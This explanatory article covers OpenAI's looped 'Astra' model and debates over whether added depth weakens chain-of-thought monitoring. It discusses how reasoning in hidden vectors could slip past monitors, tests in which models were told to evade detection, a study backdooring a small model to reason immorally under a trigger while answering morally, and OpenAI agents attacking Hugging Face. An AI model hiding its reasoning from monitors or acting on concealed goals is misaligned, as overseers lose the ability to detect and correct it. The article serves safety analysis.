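Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Kahn (2026) quotes two other critics in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, called the move "potentially reckless".

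OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, answered within hours. He wrote that the company cared deeply about monitoring models' reasoning, and that the depth of computation in its leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

Pachocki did not deny that Astra loops, and when Hashim's newsletter asked for details, OpenAI referred it to his post. Kahn reports that several OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model on September 3, has a short section on data and training that doesn't mention looping. OpenAI has confirmed a rough limit on depth, but not how many times Astra repeats its layers or which ones it repeats. The limit is hard to interpret because OpenAI never published the number of layers in GPT-4. Pachocki said the company would share more about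 the architecture later.

### Why developers read a model's reasoning

An ordinary transformer has to write down part of its reasoning when a task is hard enough. A second program can read that text alongside the model's actions and flag anything suspicious, so that the company can block the action or ask a person to look at it. Hashim reports that a 2025 paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere called this a "unique" but "fragile" opportunity for safety.

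The paper's first author, Tomek Korbak, later gave a second reason why monitoring works in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025), which is that models have trouble keeping information out of their reasoning even when told to. Korbak says this could end if the text drifts away from clear English, if direct or indirect training pressure changes what models write, or if developers switch to reasoning in vectors.

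OpenAI has tried to limit the training pressure on its models' written reasoning. Pachocki writes that the company hid the reasoning of its early model o1-preview from users mainly to avoid pressure to supervise that reasoning. If training scores only the results, a model gains nothing directly by keeping a bad intention out of its chain of thought. But such training also does nothing to keep the wording clear, which is why DeepSeek's R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese.

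OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) claims that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. Wildeford told Kahn that reading the reasoning was one of the only ways investigators could reconstruct how OpenAI's agents came to attack the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The written reasoning did not prevent the attack, but Hashim notes that many people think better monitoring could have stopped it much sooner.

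### The depth argument

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander explains Pachocki's defense with a four-layer model. If the middle two layers run three times, the data go through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4, for a total of eight layers of processing. An ordinary model with eight different layers does just as much sequential work before each token, and nobody would call it neuralese. On this argument, the depth of the computation is what matters for oversight, regardless of whether it comes from loops or extra layers.

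Alexander also shows why a model's depth matters for monitoring. If a harmful plan takes 1,000 layers of processing in sequence, a 100-layer model needs ten passes and must write intermediate results as text at least nine times. A 200-layer model needs five passes and must write results four times, and a 1,000-layer model could finish the plan before writing anything. Doubling the depth therefore gives a monitor about half as many chances to notice the plan.

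Redwood Research has proposed a way to measure this. It counts the longest chain of simple operations that a system can run without passing through ordinary text. For a standard transformer, the answer is roughly the number of layers multiplied by

4 log₂(*d*) + log₂(*n*) + 17,

where *d* is the length of the hidden state, *n* is the number of tokens in the text, and both logarithms are rounded up. With vectors of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, each layer counts for 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86 operations. The table applies this to four systems built from the same 100 layers.

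| System | Longest chain without text |
|---|---|
| Answers at once | 8,600 |
| Writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning first | 8,600 |
| Runs all its layers twice for each token | 17,200 |
| Reasons in 1,000 continuous thoughts | 8,600,000 |

By this measure, a model with a few loops is far closer to today's models than to a large version of Coconut. Redwood Research says no open model that reasons in ordinary text has a depth above 17,000.

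However, Redwood Research also finds that open models have hardly become deeper in recent years, so doubling their depth by looping would equal years of normal growth. This weakens Alexander's suggestion that developers have been adding layers all along without complaint. By his own figures, GPT-3 had 96 layers in 2020, and leading models now have about 100. Astra may not be such a large jump, though, since "within a factor of two" could mean anything from half of GPT-4's depth to double it.

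Doubling a model's layers could also more than double the number of steps it can follow. In Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments with rearrangements, a model with 24 layers could follow more than five times as many steps as one with 12.

### Where looping could lead

Many critics are more worried about later models than about Astra. Several experts told Kahn they feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, warned that OpenAI could greatly increase the number of loops, according to Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, a Turkish report based on TechCrunch's coverage. A looped model's depth is easier to increase because it can reuse its layers, whereas doubling the depth of an ordinary model requires training and storing about twice as many.

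This is why some researchers want to ban looping entirely. Hashim says they see any step in this direction as "crossing the Rubicon". A ban would be easy to state, but it would forbid a model that runs 60 layers twice while allowing an ordinary model with 200 layers, which can compute for longer without writing. A limit on depth would avoid that problem, though companies could keep arguing for a slightly higher limit.

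Extra loops also leave less compute for writing tokens. Suppose a company has enough compute for 1.2 million layer runs per question. The model can write 10,000 tokens at 120 layers per token, 5,000 at 240, and only ten at 120,000. Alexander argues that there is a best balance between the quality of each token and the number of tokens, and that OpenAI must have found it at a few loops. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a forum post, adds that repeating the same layers on one token presumably stops helping at some point. It still describes Astra as a step toward more opaque reasoning and says the important question is how big a step. These limits depend on current compute budgets and training methods, so they are less reassuring about the models that critics worry about most.

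Another forum post, *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, questions whether Pachocki's figure limits depth. A looped model can save memory by letting later loops overwrite the attention vectors that earlier loops stored. If a model loops ten times but has room for only five sets of vectors, the sixth loop overwrites the first loop's set, so the first loop at the next token reads what the sixth loop produced at the previous one. Information has then moved back to an earlier loop without becoming a token, and each further token can add another five loops to the chain of computation. Pachocki didn't specify whether he was measuring depth for one token or for a whole response. Nothing public shows that Astra shares vectors this way.

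The post also describes a test in which OpenAI's models read long lists of small calculations and had to give the final number without writing any steps. Astra could handle about four times as many steps as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and about three times as many when the author changed the problems to block statistical shortcuts. The author concludes that OpenAI's depth figure is a poor guide to how much a model can work out in sequence without writing. That conclusion is plausible, but it rests on one person's unreviewed test, and the test doesn't show that Astra has a hidden path for its reasoning. If doubling the depth can multiply a small model's reach by five, a change within Pachocki's limit could produce a gap of this size.

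### Why Astra is harder to monitor

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card calls this a "substantial decrease", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection. Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions in OpenAI's alignment tests overall. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports that the newer model is even harder to monitor in some tests.

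Pachocki's essay *An Alien Mind* says that OpenAI's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing", and gives three causes, none of which is looping. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other models and tools, and OpenAI has to supervise some of those messages. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and controlling it. Better training on text has also made them much smarter even when they write no reasoning.

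Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, examines whether looping could have caused the decline. According to the summary in 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, he finds no evidence that it did. He thinks a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs less written reasoning. Luna, another model in the GPT-5.6 family, uses 80 percent more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, yet nobody calls Sol less interpretable for using fewer tokens.

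Raschka is right that nobody has publicly traced the decline to looping, but shorter reasoning can't be the whole explanation. The Stack quotes the card as saying that Astra was less monitorable than Sol "across most output token lengths", so the difference remains when the two models write about the same amount. A model that can do more without writing might leave more of its reasoning out at any length, which would fit Pachocki's third cause. But looping is one way to give a model that ability, so it could still be responsible. Redwood Research calls the cause unclear and says the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant contributor. OpenAI could test the effect of looping by training two smaller models on the same data with the same amount of computation, one with loops and one without, and comparing how well monitors do on each.

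### Whether detectors could replace reading

If models did move their reasoning into vectors, developers might still be able to train programs to detect dangerous reasoning there. *Ulterior Motives* (Ramjee, 2026) tested this on a small GPT-2 model that reasons in continuous thoughts. The training data contained 10,000 social situations, each with a moral and an immoral line of reasoning. Ramjee trained the model to reason immorally when the prompt contained a certain marker, but still to give a moral answer unless a second marker was also present. The model's answers were moral 94.2 percent of the time with no marker, 91.7 percent with only the first marker, and 12.4 percent with both.

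The detector was a weighted sum of the numbers in one vector. Ramjee trained it on prompts where the model's answers differed, then tested it on prompts where nearly all the answers were acceptable. It had 89.4 percent accuracy in identifying whether the model had been set to reason immorally when it used the first of the six vectors, and 58.3 percent when it used the sixth. Guessing would give 50 percent.

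These results may overstate how much the detector learned about immoral reasoning. In both training and testing, the prompts it had to pick out were the ones that contained the first marker, so it may partly have recognized traces of that marker. That could also explain why accuracy fell in later vectors. Ramjee acknowledges that the model was very small and that planted behavior may differ from behavior that arises on its own. Even a perfect detector of this kind would need labeled examples and would test only whether one property was present, whereas a person reading text can notice a problem that nobody thought to look for.

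Pachocki hopes to combine the two approaches by giving monitors access to a model's hidden states as well as its text. Redwood Research thinks such work is worthwhile but doubts that it can fully replace readable reasoning, and expects it to become less effective as models grow.

### What pushes developers each way

Looping is attractive mainly because it gets more out of a smaller, cheaper model, and Kahn notes that many businesses complain about the cost of the most advanced ones. It can also improve accuracy. The Decoder's *Math needs thinking time, everyday knowledge needs memory* describes a German study of a 12-layer model with about 200 million parameters. When each layer could repeat up to three times, the model scored 22 percent higher in mathematics. It also scored 6.4 percent higher than a 36-layer model that used the same amount of computation. Looping barely helped with everyday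 knowledge, which a model has to store in its parameters. The study was small, but it suggests why a company that wants to automate mathematics might accept some loss of readability.

These benefits are a reason to add a few loops to a model that still writes, but not yet to drop the writing, because models that reason in vectors are harder to train and have done badly on long problems. Companies also have a practical reason to keep reasoning readable. Pachocki expects progress in AI to depend increasingly on developers' confidence in monitoring, so a company that gave up its best way to check a model might have to delay releasing it.

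Other developers besides OpenAI are interested in these designs. According to Mynet, *The Information* says that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have discussed recurrent depth, but this doesn't show that either company uses it. Google DeepMind has released DiffusionGemma, which revises a whole stretch of text over several rounds and passes vectors from one round to the next along with the words. Redwood Research counts this as a large increase in depth, while Google DeepMind's researchers argue that they can often work out what the vectors represent. The open model Kimi K3 is also deeper than a standard transformer with the same number of layers, because some of its layers update a running memory. Redwood Research finds that "somewhat concerning". Two other open models, Nanbeige and Ouro, use loops. All of these models still produce text.

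Public commitments to readable reasoning are weak. OpenAI calls preserving it a "core goal" of its research but has not published a maximum depth. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, advises developers to prefer architectures that need written steps for long reasoning, until other methods give similar insight into a model. But this advice applies only "all else equal", and a company is most tempted to switch architectures when the new one is cheaper or better.

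One commenter discussing the 2025 paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* similarly complained that it "doesn't commit anyone to anything". The commenter expected companies to abandon readable reasoning by default, but hoped that wider awareness of the danger would at least delay this. Redwood Research (2026) has since proposed that companies regularly publish how much latent reasoning their architectures allow, and that outsiders check what they publish. Depth is convenient to report because a company can calculate it before training. According to Mynet, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that laws may be needed to prevent a race to the bottom.

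The best-known dated forecast is still *AI 2027*, in which a fictional company adopts neuralese in March 2027. The reports about Astra came six months before that date but describe something much more limited, since Astra apparently loops only a few times before it has to produce a token. Pachocki has given no date, but he expects monitoring to get harder for reasons that don't depend on changes in architecture. If he is right, models could go on writing out their reasoning for years while developers learn less and less from it.
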